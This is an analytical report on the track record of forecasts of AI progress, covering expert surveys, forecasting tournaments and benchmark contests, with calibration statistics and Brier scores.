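People who name probabilities expect human-level AI much later than people who name years. When Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, human-level AI reached a 50% chance after 34 years for those who named probabilities and 17 for those who named years. The surveys of 2016, 2019 and 2022 showed the same effect, but it is less consistent for narrow tasks. In a sample of ten tasks from the 2016 survey, people who named probabilities gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two.

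The effect of the question's form makes it hard to say how surprised researchers are by an outcome. If human-level AI arrived 20 years after the 2023 survey, it would fall at the 50th percentile of the typical forecast under one form of the question and at the 30th under the other. Both halves were random samples of the same population, so neither answer is better evidence of what researchers really think. A planner should probably treat the gap between the two answers as extra uncertainty, beyond the range that either group states.

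Another change of wording has a larger effect. AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, and the gap was also over sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The two dates should be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Some of the gap may come from the surrounding questions, because respondents consider several specific jobs before they are asked about all of them. Adamczewski found seven papers that cited either 2023 result, and six gave only the date for tasks.

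### Scoring the 2016 survey

The forecasts of human-level AI can't be scored yet, but the 2016 respondents also gave dates for 32 narrower tasks, such as transcribing speech in a noisy room, writing simple Python programs and folding laundry. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked the tasks in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. To allow for the one-year window in the definition, Levermore compared the results with what respondents had expected after five and a half years.

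Levermore judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, with a 90% range of 7 to 15 because some of the judgments were debatable. The median forecasts implied that about 9 would be achieved. If the tasks were independent, the number achieved would have a standard deviation of about 2.2, so it could easily have fallen anywhere from 5 to 13 even if the forecasts were well calibrated. The result therefore rules out only a large error in the forecasts of the overall pace.

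The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.19, where lower is better. Someone who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. Someone who knew roughly how many tasks to expect but not which ones, and so gave each a 29% chance, would have scored about 0.215. This suggests that the researchers knew something, but not a great deal, about which tasks would come first. Levermore estimates that shortcuts in the method, such as rounding most probabilities down to the nearest one that respondents had stated, raised the score by 5–10%, so the researchers' true score was probably a little better than 0.19.

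Levermore then recalculated the score as if the researchers had expected every task later or sooner.

| Change to every forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as long | 0.26–0.27 |
| 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| None | 0.19 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.21 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.26–0.27 |

At face value, the researchers' dates were close to the best they could have given, but the rounding makes the score jump when a date crosses the cut-off. A task with a 50% chance after five years counts as 50%, but may count as only 10% if the date moves to six years. Many of the stated dates were at five years, so delaying them by a fifth worsens the score more than it should. The comparison therefore rules out a large bias in either direction, but not a small one.

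Some of the researchers' errors also cancelled out in the total. Levermore judged that AI progressed faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. These errors matter even when the average is right, because a safety plan usually concerns one capability, such as writing code that exploits a security flaw.

An earlier count by Zhang and colleagues instead found fewer milestones reached than forecast. The 2016 forecasts implied that 3.92 of the tracked milestones would be reached by January 2022, but only 2 were. The 2019 forecasts implied 1.65, and 1 was reached. Neither difference was statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues counted only publicly demonstrated achievements, and noted that the latest models might already be capable of several language tasks that nobody had tested them on. Levermore used a more lenient standard and counted a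 year later, after ChatGPT's release.

Changes in the researchers' forecasts between surveys were also mixed. Respondents in 2019 gave earlier dates than those in 2016 for 13 of 18 milestones, though they were answering a stricter question. In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, forecasts were later than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared. So the evidence up to early 2023 is against the claim that machine-learning researchers always expect AI progress to come later than it does.

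### The ten-year questions

Half of the 2016 respondents estimated the probability that each task would be feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. Scoring the forecasts fully would mean judging all 32 tasks and comparing the number achieved with the sum of the probabilities. For a few tasks, the outcome is clear enough to compare with the date by which the 2016 respondents collectively gave the task a 50% chance of being feasible.

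| Task | 50% chance by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat top players at poker | Mid-2021 | July 2019 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Late 2033 | March 2020 |
| Beat the best human players at Angry Birds | Mid-2020 | Still not achieved in June 2022 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2049 or later | Feasible by August 2026 |

The first three rows come from Zhang and colleagues. They don't state the 2016 respondents' date for the Putnam, but they report that the 2019 respondents' date was 29.3 years earlier. The 2019 respondents can't have given a date before their own survey, so the 2016 date must have been 2048 or later. By August 2026, AI had solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so it could almost certainly have matched the best Putnam entrants.

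The Atari result took less than four years, though the 2016 respondents had expected it to take about seventeen. Researchers surveyed in 2019, five or six months before DeepMind announced the result, still gave 2024 as the year by which it was 50% likely. Progress was slower than expected on Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers of blocks with a catapult. Respondents in both years thought it would be the first of the milestones to be reached.

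We can't calculate a surprise rate from these four, because we compare them with medians rather than ranges. It is also easier to confirm that AI has done a task than that it hasn't, so a list of clear outcomes will include too many tasks that AI did earlier than forecast. The four do show that forecast dates for individual tasks were wrong by a decade or more, even though the total in 2023 was about right.

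Other tasks have no clear outcome, such as composing a song good enough to reach the US Top 40. Respondents who named probabilities gave a median of 27.5% that AI could do this within ten years, while those who named years gave a 50% chance at ten years. If AI could do it by 2026, the Brier scores are 0.53 and 0.25, and if it couldn't, they are 0.08 and 0.25. But the lack of a hit would not prove that AI can't write one, and a song might reach the charts because people were curious about how it was made. Zhang and colleagues avoided the first problem in 2019 by asking about a song that actually reaches the Top 40.

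### Famous mathematics problems

In 2023 AI Impacts added a harder mathematical task to the survey. The AI is given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, and must solve one "without more input from humans". When researchers were asked again in December 2024, the median estimate for when AI would manage this was about 2054 among more than 1,000 respondents, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

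OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, 21 months after the survey and about 28 years before the median date. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Understanding AI reported in November that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the 20th, found with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach, so his proof fits the words "without more input from humans" less well than OpenAI's solution does.

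Todd gives only the median, so whether the event fell outside the researchers' stated ranges has to be estimated. In 2023, the typical respondent who named years for human-level AI put the 10% date a quarter of the way to the 50% date. The same proportion would put the 10% date for the mathematics problem in about 2032. For September 2026 to fall inside an 80% range centred on 2054, the 10% date would have to be about one seventeenth of the way to the median, an unusually lopsided forecast. The typical respondent was therefore probably surprised by a wide margin.

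This may be partly because researchers expected AI to keep the weaknesses it had at the time. The 2023 respondents thought AI would write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a famous mathematics problem or routinely produce publishable theorems. Grace and colleagues compare this with the April 2024 AI Index, an annual report on the field, which described AI as better than people at several language and image tests but worse at competition-level mathematics. Three months later, a DeepMind system reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers who answered in December 2024 could have known this, but their median forecast was still three decades away.

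People who followed AI more closely than most made a similar mistake. Todd, who had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Todd had expected a larger gap between difficult problems with known answers, on which AI was improving quickly, and problems that need a new idea.

This is the largest error in the surveys so far, but it counts as little more than one surprise. The Putnam contest, publishable theorems and famous open problems all depend on mathematical reasoning, so the same advances probably brought all three forward.

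### The thirteen-year shift

Repeated surveys also show how much researchers' forecasts change. From 2016 to 2022, the year by which they gave human-level AI a 50% chance moved only from 2061 to 2060. In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, it moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047. Over the same fourteen months, the equivalent date for the automation of all occupations moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

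A change in who answered does not explain the shift. AI Impacts invited authors from six publications and conferences in 2023 instead of two, but those from the original two held very similar opinions to the rest. Forecasts for near-term tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, the forecasts for 21 moved earlier and those for 11 moved later, and the average change was one year.

A shift in the median doesn't prove that the earlier ranges were too narrow. In 2022 the combined forecast gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060, so the new median of 2047 was well inside the range. But the width of a forecast also implies how much the forecaster should expect to revise it. If the forecaster is calibrated, the variance of today's forecast equals the total variance of all revisions until the event happens.

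Suppose the 2022 forecast had a standard deviation of 30 years, and that the information needed to settle the date would arrive evenly over the 38 years to 2060. Fourteen months of information should then remove about 28 of the variance of 900, which corresponds to a typical revision of about 5 years. The actual revision was 13 years, two and a half times as large. With a standard deviation of 50 years, the typical revision would be about 9 years, and a 13-year shift would be unremarkable.

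From 2016 to 2023, the same method (with the 30-year figure) gives a typical revision of about 12 years. The actual revision was 14 years, which is not unusual, but nearly all of it came in the last fourteen months. Those months, which included the release of ChatGPT, may have been unusually informative, or researchers may have been slow to react to earlier progress and then caught up. The calculation is only a rough guide, because different people answered each time and information about AI doesn't arrive evenly.

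In the only comparison that follows the same people, forecasts moved later. Zhang and colleagues matched 49 respondents' answers from 2016 and 2019 and found that the 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change was not statistically significant, but it is a reason not to assume that every revision will be towards earlier dates.

For planners, the speed of the shift matters as much as its direction. Someone relying on the 2022 median would have expected to have 38 years to prepare. Based on the same kind of survey fourteen months later, they would have expected 24. A plan that depends on the median should allow for revisions of this size between surveys.

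### What averaged curves hide

Grace and colleagues calculate the headline dates by fitting a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, then averaging the curves. Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data and found that both steps lose information about individual ranges.

The curve is a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters and so can't generally pass through three points. In the worst cases it matches two of them and misses the third badly, and the third is always the 10% or the 90% point. For example, one respondent thought an event was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. These hardly affect the average curve, but they distort respondents' 80% ranges, which run from the 10% point to the 90% point, so the original answers are better for counting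 surprises.

The averaging has a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers by another method and got a 50% date of 2058 instead of 2061. For the 2023 survey, Adamczewski took the median of the curves instead of the mean and combined the questions about tasks and occupations. This moved the 50% date from 2047 to 2073 and the 20% date, which matters more for safety, from 2031 to 2048. Adamczewski has little confidence that the median is the better choice, so the difference is best read as a measure of how much the headline date depends on the analyst's choices.

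The respondents disagree more widely than a single curve can show. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. The published charts include a 95% band around the average curve, but this shows only how precisely the survey measures the average. A band that contained 95% of the individual curves would cover nearly the whole chart.

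Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance of machines being able to do every occupation within ten years was 0%, and the mean was 6%. If it happened by 2033, the mean forecast would look poor but defensible, even though at least half of those respondents had called the event impossible.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, accepts much of this. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists the "inconsistent and unreliable" predictions of experts as a weakness, and says that people who disagree so widely must each be fairly inaccurate on average. Grace adds that we can't tell from this whether the group's combined forecast is any good.

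### Tasks that are still unachieved

The 2016 survey shows how long late surprises can take to appear. If researchers' 80% ranges for all 32 tasks were well calibrated, AI should eventually achieve about three tasks before their 10% dates and about three after their 90% dates. By Levermore's cut-off, only one task's 90% date had passed. There could therefore have been at most one late surprise, however slow progress had been, while AI could have achieved any of the tasks before its 10% date.

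Levermore's count largely avoids this problem because it covers all 32 tasks, but the comparison between 2054 and 2026 does not. Mathematics stands out partly because it came early. The survey also includes physical tasks, such as wiring a new house, whose forecasts may prove too optimistic.

Late surprises are also harder to prove. Developers announce when their AI achieves a famous task early, but if a task stays undone, the researchers who expected it can reply that it was feasible and no large lab had tried. Zhang and colleagues consider this explanation for the Angry Birds contest, which has attracted mostly academic groups with modest computing resources, although its organisers think that current methods are unsuited to the game. Asking when a task will be publicly achieved makes the outcome easier to check, but the forecast then depends on what companies choose to work on as well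 as on what their systems can do.

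## Open forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check than forecasts of whether AI could fold laundry if a large lab tried, because a benchmark gives a score. Three projects have invited volunteers or paid forecasters to predict what scores and other quantities would be on dates fixed in advance: Jacob Steinhardt's contest from 2021, a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, and a yearly survey by AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI.

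Most of the participants were not senior AI researchers. Steinhardt used Hypermind's paid forecasters, anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media. Epoch AI reports that 73% of AI Digest's respondents claimed professional or academic experience in AI, and that 80% of those claimed five years or less, so only about one respondent in seven claimed more than five years. The results show how hard AI progress is to forecast for people who follow the subject and have a reason to be accurate, but they don't measure how often senior researchers are surprised.

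### Steinhardt's contest

Hypermind's forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

| Benchmark | Central forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
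| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the AI) | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

The only result below its central forecast was on adversarial CIFAR-10, which measures robustness, a safety property. Steinhardt found this worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing faster than expected and safety more slowly. One benchmark is weak evidence for that, but a safety plan can fail if a dangerous capability arrives earlier than forecast or if the defence against it arrives later.

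The result on MATH came from Minerva, a Google language model. Its developers gave it extra training on mathematical text, prompted it to reason step by step, and took a majority vote over many attempts at each problem. The vote alone added almost 17 percentage points, while making the model nearly nine times larger added only about 7. A forecaster extending the few MATH scores published by 2021 could not have predicted Minerva's score, but other benchmarks had shown that scores could rise quickly. On LAMBADA, an earlier language test, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Hypermind's forecasters still thought it extremely unlikely that any model would exceed 20% on MATH by June 2022, according to Planned Obsolescence.

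Low pay might explain some of the error, since prizes averaged about $20 per question. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record. Using software that put no limit on the width of the distribution, Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would be above 50.3%, the score Minerva reached in 2022.

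Hypermind's 2021 forecasts for MATH in later years were also far too low:

| Date | Central forecast made in 2021 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 31% | At least 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | At least 94.8% |

The last figure comes from a separate Metaculus question by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, on the best score by 1 January 2025. The 2021 forecast range for June 2025 was roughly 40% to 60%, though limits in Hypermind's software may have made it too narrow. Most of the error in all four rows comes from the jump in 2022, so the errors are closer to a single surprise than to four independent ones.

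### Did the forecasters learn from the first miss?

Hypermind's forecasters could revise their answers after seeing the 2022 results. By July 2022 they had raised their central forecast for MATH in June 2023 from 21% to 64.1%. The actual score of 69.6% fell inside their final range, which was narrower than those of Steinhardt and the Metaculus forecasters. They seem to have corrected the centre of their range without widening it much.

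Hypermind's forecasters adjusted their MMLU forecasts too little. Their central forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, only five points above the existing record. Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining the strengths of two existing models, Minerva and DeepMind's Chinchilla, could already yield about 74%. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, far above Hypermind's range.

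Over both years, three of six results fell outside Hypermind's 90% ranges, when fewer than one should have. If the six results were independent, a calibrated forecaster would do this badly only 1.6% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that because the three misses shared a cause, advances in language models. All three results were above the ranges, so the forecasters needed to raise their forecasts for language benchmarks as well as widen their ranges.

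People inside the companies already knew some of these results. One entrant in the Hypermind contest, commenting on Steinhardt's review, said they had learned GPT-4's MMLU score many months before the public and had stayed out of that question for this reason. A developer planning safeguards can therefore expect fewer surprises about its own models than an outside forecaster, or a regulator who relies on public forecasts, can.

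Steinhardt's forecasts for June 2023 did much better, as did those of the Metaculus crowd, which gave similar answers. Steinhardt's 80% range for MATH ran from 55% to 90%, with a median of 73%. It came out of an hour's discussion with a research group, which approached the question in several ways:

- The best score had been rising by 2.9 points a month, which would take it to 85% by June 2023. But progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after the first big gain. At 60% of the old pace, the score would reach 71%.
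- The group listed possible improvements, such as better ways of choosing among a model's answers, and guessed how much each would add. A total gain of 14 to 28 points seemed plausible.
- Based on how often labs had published relevant models, there was about a 12% chance of no significant progress at all.

Steinhardt then raised the forecast slightly towards the Metaculus median. The group had listed most of the actual causes of the gain, but had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data. Two good forecasts (for MATH and MMLU) don't establish that the method works, but the range here came from several separate lines of reasoning, including one that assumed nothing would happen.

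Steinhardt's experience is also the contest's best evidence about researchers. In 2021 Steinhardt was startled that Hypermind expected 52% on MATH by 2025, and was unsure whether even the top of Steinhardt's own forecast range would have reached 50%. Steinhardt suspects that the median machine-learning researcher expected still less. When the group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do. But Planned Obsolescence looked for other researchers' advance predictions and found none, so this part of the case relies on impressions. A year later Steinhardt wrote down numerical forecasts with reasons and beat Hypermind's forecasters, so careful written forecasts may be better than the opinions researchers give in conversation.

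### Two opposite biases that cancel out

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI safety, commissioned a tournament on Metaculus with 111 questions about AI progress. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) compared those answers with the crowd's combined forecast on the day each question closed.

The outcome percentiles were spread about evenly overall, which suggests good calibration. But Prieto also sorted the questions into four groups, and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of papers researchers would post on various AI topics. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though chance could explain this. The difference between benchmarks and the other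 groups was statistically significant.

Two biased sets of forecasts can look calibrated when combined. Suppose, for example, that half the questions are about benchmarks and half about publications, and let *u* be the outcome percentile divided by 100. For a calibrated forecaster, every value of *u* is equally likely, so its density is 1 everywhere. Suppose instead that the density is 2*u* for benchmarks, so that high percentiles are more common, and 2(1 − *u*) for publications, so that low ones are. The average of the two densities is *u* + (1 − *u*) = 1, the same as for a calibrated forecaster.

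| Share of outcomes | Benchmarks | Publications | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median forecast | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.25% | 9.75% | 5% |
| Above the 95th percentile | 9.75% | 0.25% | 5% |
| Outside the 90% range | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Even within each group, 10% of results fall outside the 90% range, as they should. The bias is visible only when we count the surprises above and below the range separately. A planner who saw only the last row would leave the benchmark forecasts unchanged, although results would exceed the 95th percentile almost twice as often as they should. Raising every forecast to correct the benchmark bias would make the publication forecasts worse.

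The even spread in Prieto's data is also weaker evidence of calibration than it seems. With only 69 outcomes, the test Prieto used (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) rejects calibration only if the share of outcomes below some percentile differs from the expected share by about 16 percentage points or more. The forecasts could have passed even if a fifth of the outcomes had been above the 95th percentile.

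Prieto gives one sign that some of the ranges were faulty. When forecasters expected too much progress, the outcome was more likely to be below their 10th percentile than between their 10th and 50th. For a calibrated forecaster, an outcome is four times as likely to be between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th. If about half of all outcomes were below the median, more than a quarter were below the 10th percentile.

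Prieto is wary of concluding that AI does surprisingly well on tests while its wider effects lag behind, because some of the other quantities have little to do with AI progress. The computing questions included the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest lacked the graphics chips used to train AI. The number of papers posted in six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they provide little evidence about the period since.

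The crowd's accuracy was poor even apart from bias. Metaculus used a version of the logarithmic score in which higher is better and a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the allowed range gets zero. The average score for these forecasts was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of the site's numerical questions, and about 30% of the forecasts did no better than an even spread. Scores were about the same on questions that closed two years before the answer as on those that closed within a year of it, unlike the economists' overconfidence, which grew when they forecast more than a year ahead. Scores were also no better on questions with more forecasters, though every question had at least 25.

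A mix of top forecasters and AI safety specialists did considerably better in an earlier Metaculus series. Their forecasts on numerical questions scored an average of 1.77 and showed no sign of bias. That average covers only 11 questions, which may have been easier.

### The 2025 survey

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts and scenarios, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The respondents forecast the best scores AI would reach on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. They expected much faster progress than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys did, and half thought human-level AI would arrive by 2030.

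*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) charts the spread of respondents' answers. Respondents could also add their own 80% ranges, and Epoch AI counted how many contained the result.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
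| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the code supplied at the start and 1 is that of an expert's reference solution.

Overall, 81% of the 684 ranges contained the result, almost exactly the intended 80%. These forecasters were far better calibrated than most of the professionals in other fields. This is one of the few direct measurements of individual AI forecasters' ranges, and it suggests that people can be well calibrated about benchmark scores a year ahead.

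There are good reasons not to rely too much on the coverage figure. Fewer than two in five respondents gave a range for any one benchmark, and those who did may have been more practised forecasters than the rest. The 684 ranges cover only five outcomes, which tend to rise together, so one more large jump that year could have made the figure much worse. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after first publishing its analysis, and the coverage figure may still be based on the lower score.

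The median FrontierMath forecast happened to fall close to the result, but it too combines opposite errors. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was still open. About a third of the respondents had already answered, and their median was about 30 points below the eventual result, so o3's 24% exceeded their year-end forecast before 2025 had begun. The other two thirds answered after the announcement, and their median was about 10 points too high.

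A single announcement therefore moved the typical forecast by about 40 points, and the people who reacted to it forecast too high. Epoch AI's reviewer also overshot, predicting in May 2025 that the best score would clearly exceed 50% by December. A planner who revises a forecast after every impressive result could overshoot too.

Rankings that mix early and late forecasts also partly reward people for waiting. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 41st overall but 8th among the 138 people who answered before o3, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

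### Starting points and moving tests

Some of the survey's errors came from the figures respondents received. The organisers told them that the best Cybench score was 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. The median forecast was 62%, a rise of 27 points, and the same rise from 45% would have given 72% and halved the error. Some respondents also thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test for fear of more scrutiny.

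The SWE-bench Verified forecast of 88% had the opposite problem. OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3, and many people reasoned that scores rise quickly once they are that high. But o3's score was the best of five attempts, and the survey's rules allowed only one. Under those rules, the record at the end of December was 62%. The forecast was also higher than the 87% of problems that all models combined had ever solved in Epoch AI's own tests, though that figure came too late for the forecasters to know it.

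Benchmarks can change, and their results can be incomplete. OSWorld's maintainers altered most of its tasks in July 2025, and about 10% of the tasks depend on live websites, so scores from different months are hard to compare. The RE-Bench result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Nobody had scored Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have done better. A gap of a few points between forecast and score on either benchmark could therefore come from the measurement as easily as from the forecast.

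### OpenAI's risk levels

Survey respondents also gave the probability that OpenAI would report a higher risk level for its own models by the end of 2025. Under its 2023 Preparedness Framework, the company rated each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, before accounting for safeguards.

| Area | Change | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
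| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | No answer |

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025. For the other three areas, the probabilities add up to 1.55, but all three events happened. The forecasts' Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. But if the events were independent, the forecasts implied a 12% chance of all three happening, so this isn't strong evidence of bias.

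The verdict also depends on one disputable answer. Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons unanswered because OpenAI had changed the category's definition when it rewrote the framework. But Epoch AI lists the answer as yes, since GPT-5.2 seems to have met the original definition. Without this question, the Brier score falls to 0.14, which looks quite good.

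Respondents' reasons help explain the 30%. A model could reach the high level by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat, or by meaningfully helping someone with basic training. Many respondents doubted that AI would come up with truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. They also doubted that it would meaningfully help people with basic training, but they were wrong about that, as were the superforecasters and biology experts in a separate study that year. A forecaster who considers only the hardest way to cross a capability threshold will underestimate the probability of crossing it.

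OpenAI decides whether to report a higher level, so these questions are partly about the company's behaviour. Some respondents expected it to understate the risks, which could have made them too sceptical about all of the areas. But that can't explain why they rated the biological and related risks least likely to rise.

### Revenue and public concern

Respondents made their largest error on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue (a month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 57.7% of the individual 80% ranges contained this figure, so the surprise rate was 42% instead of the expected 20%.

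Part of the error probably came from the organisers' outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct figure. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose by a factor of about 4.8. A less likely explanation is that some respondents thought the question meant total revenue for the year, which would be lower. Of the 33 who explained their forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and only two to the full year.

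By contrast, respondents overestimated how much public concern would grow. The pollster Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and about 0.4% had been naming computers or advancing technology. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, but the actual figure was about 0.6%. The individual forecasts included ranges, 73% of which contained the result.

These two errors complicate the idea that AI improves quickly on tests but has slow effects. Public concern and the publication counts on Metaculus fit that pattern, but revenue doesn't. Planners need a separate record for each kind of forecast, because they can't apply a correction that works for benchmark scores to revenue or public opinion.

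The revenue forecasts are also the survey's clearest hint about researchers. The respondents expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else but forecast only about half the actual revenue, so most researchers would probably have forecast even less. The same inference doesn't work for benchmarks, because people who expected human-level AI after 2030 tended to forecast lower scores and were slightly more accurate than those who expected it sooner, though that difference could easily be chance. Jonas Vollmer, who came 10th, the highest of the AI Futures Project's named staff, did worst on SWE-bench Verified, where he expected too much progress.

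### Forecasts for 2026

The AI Futures Project and AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026, with forecasts due by 25 January. It again covers benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, so the results will show whether forecasters are still accurate on benchmarks and whether they have corrected their revenue estimates.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, forecast the 50% time horizon in January 2026, and by March the forecast looked too conservative. The longest measured horizon in January was about five hours, and according to Planned Obsolescence, the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra set the median higher, at 24 hours, in case progress had sped up, and the 20th percentile at about 15 hours.

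## Domain experts and superforecasters compared

Few of the volunteers in the open contests were senior researchers, so their results don't show whether planners should rely more on AI expertise or forecasting skill. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked specialists and superforecasters the same questions, first in a tournament in 2022 and then in a monthly panel that began in 2025.

### The 2022 tournament

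The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast the answers to 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability that each group assigned to four results in AI. The outcome percentiles below are based on the natural reading of each figure, as the chance of progress at least as fast as what happened. QuALITY is a test of understanding long passages.

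| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Outcome percentile | Experts' probability | Outcome percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 91 | 21.4% | 79 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 93 | 25% | 75 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 80 | 43.5% | 57 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 98 | 8.6% | 91 |

Of these eight forecasts, only the superforecasters' Olympiad forecast missed with a 90% range, which ends at the 95th percentile. With an 80% range, which ends at the 90th percentile, the superforecasters missed on three of their four forecasts and the experts missed on one.

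The Olympiad result also has a bias common to date questions that are scored early. If AI had failed, the question would still be open and would not be counted. The three benchmark questions don't have this problem.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, since all eight percentiles are above 50. Across the three benchmarks, the average percentile was 88 for superforecasters and 70 for experts. If the three results were independent, a calibrated group would average 88 or higher less than 1% of the time, and 70 or higher about 12% of the time. If the results were perfectly correlated, the chances would be 12% and 30%. The true chances lie somewhere between, because advances in language models drove all three scores. The superforecasters' forecasts were therefore probably too low by more than chance would explain, but chance may explain the experts' underestimates.

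These are group figures, and many individuals may have done worse. A group average of 21% could mean that every expert gave about 21%, or that three quarters gave 4% and the rest gave 74%. In the second case, most of the experts were badly surprised although the group was not. If the figure is a median, half of the experts gave a lower probability, and some may have given less than 5%.

The difference between a low central forecast and a surprise matters to a developer deciding what to prepare for. A developer who prepared for every result the experts gave at least a 5% chance would have been prepared for all four results. Using the superforecasters' figures the same way, the developer would have been prepared for all but the Olympiad result. A developer who prepared only for what either group thought most likely would have been late every time.

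### Specialists expected more progress in climate technology too

Experts beat superforecasters on AI, but over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant.

The climate questions show that expecting more progress isn't always an advantage. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

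In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the generalists did. The AI experts may have done better because they understood AI, or because people who work on a technology tend to be hopeful about it and this one happened to move fast. Six results are too few to distinguish these explanations. The climate forecasts overestimated progress, whereas experts underestimated it in the energy cost forecasts described earlier. A planner therefore has little reason to shift forecasts of every technology in the same direction.

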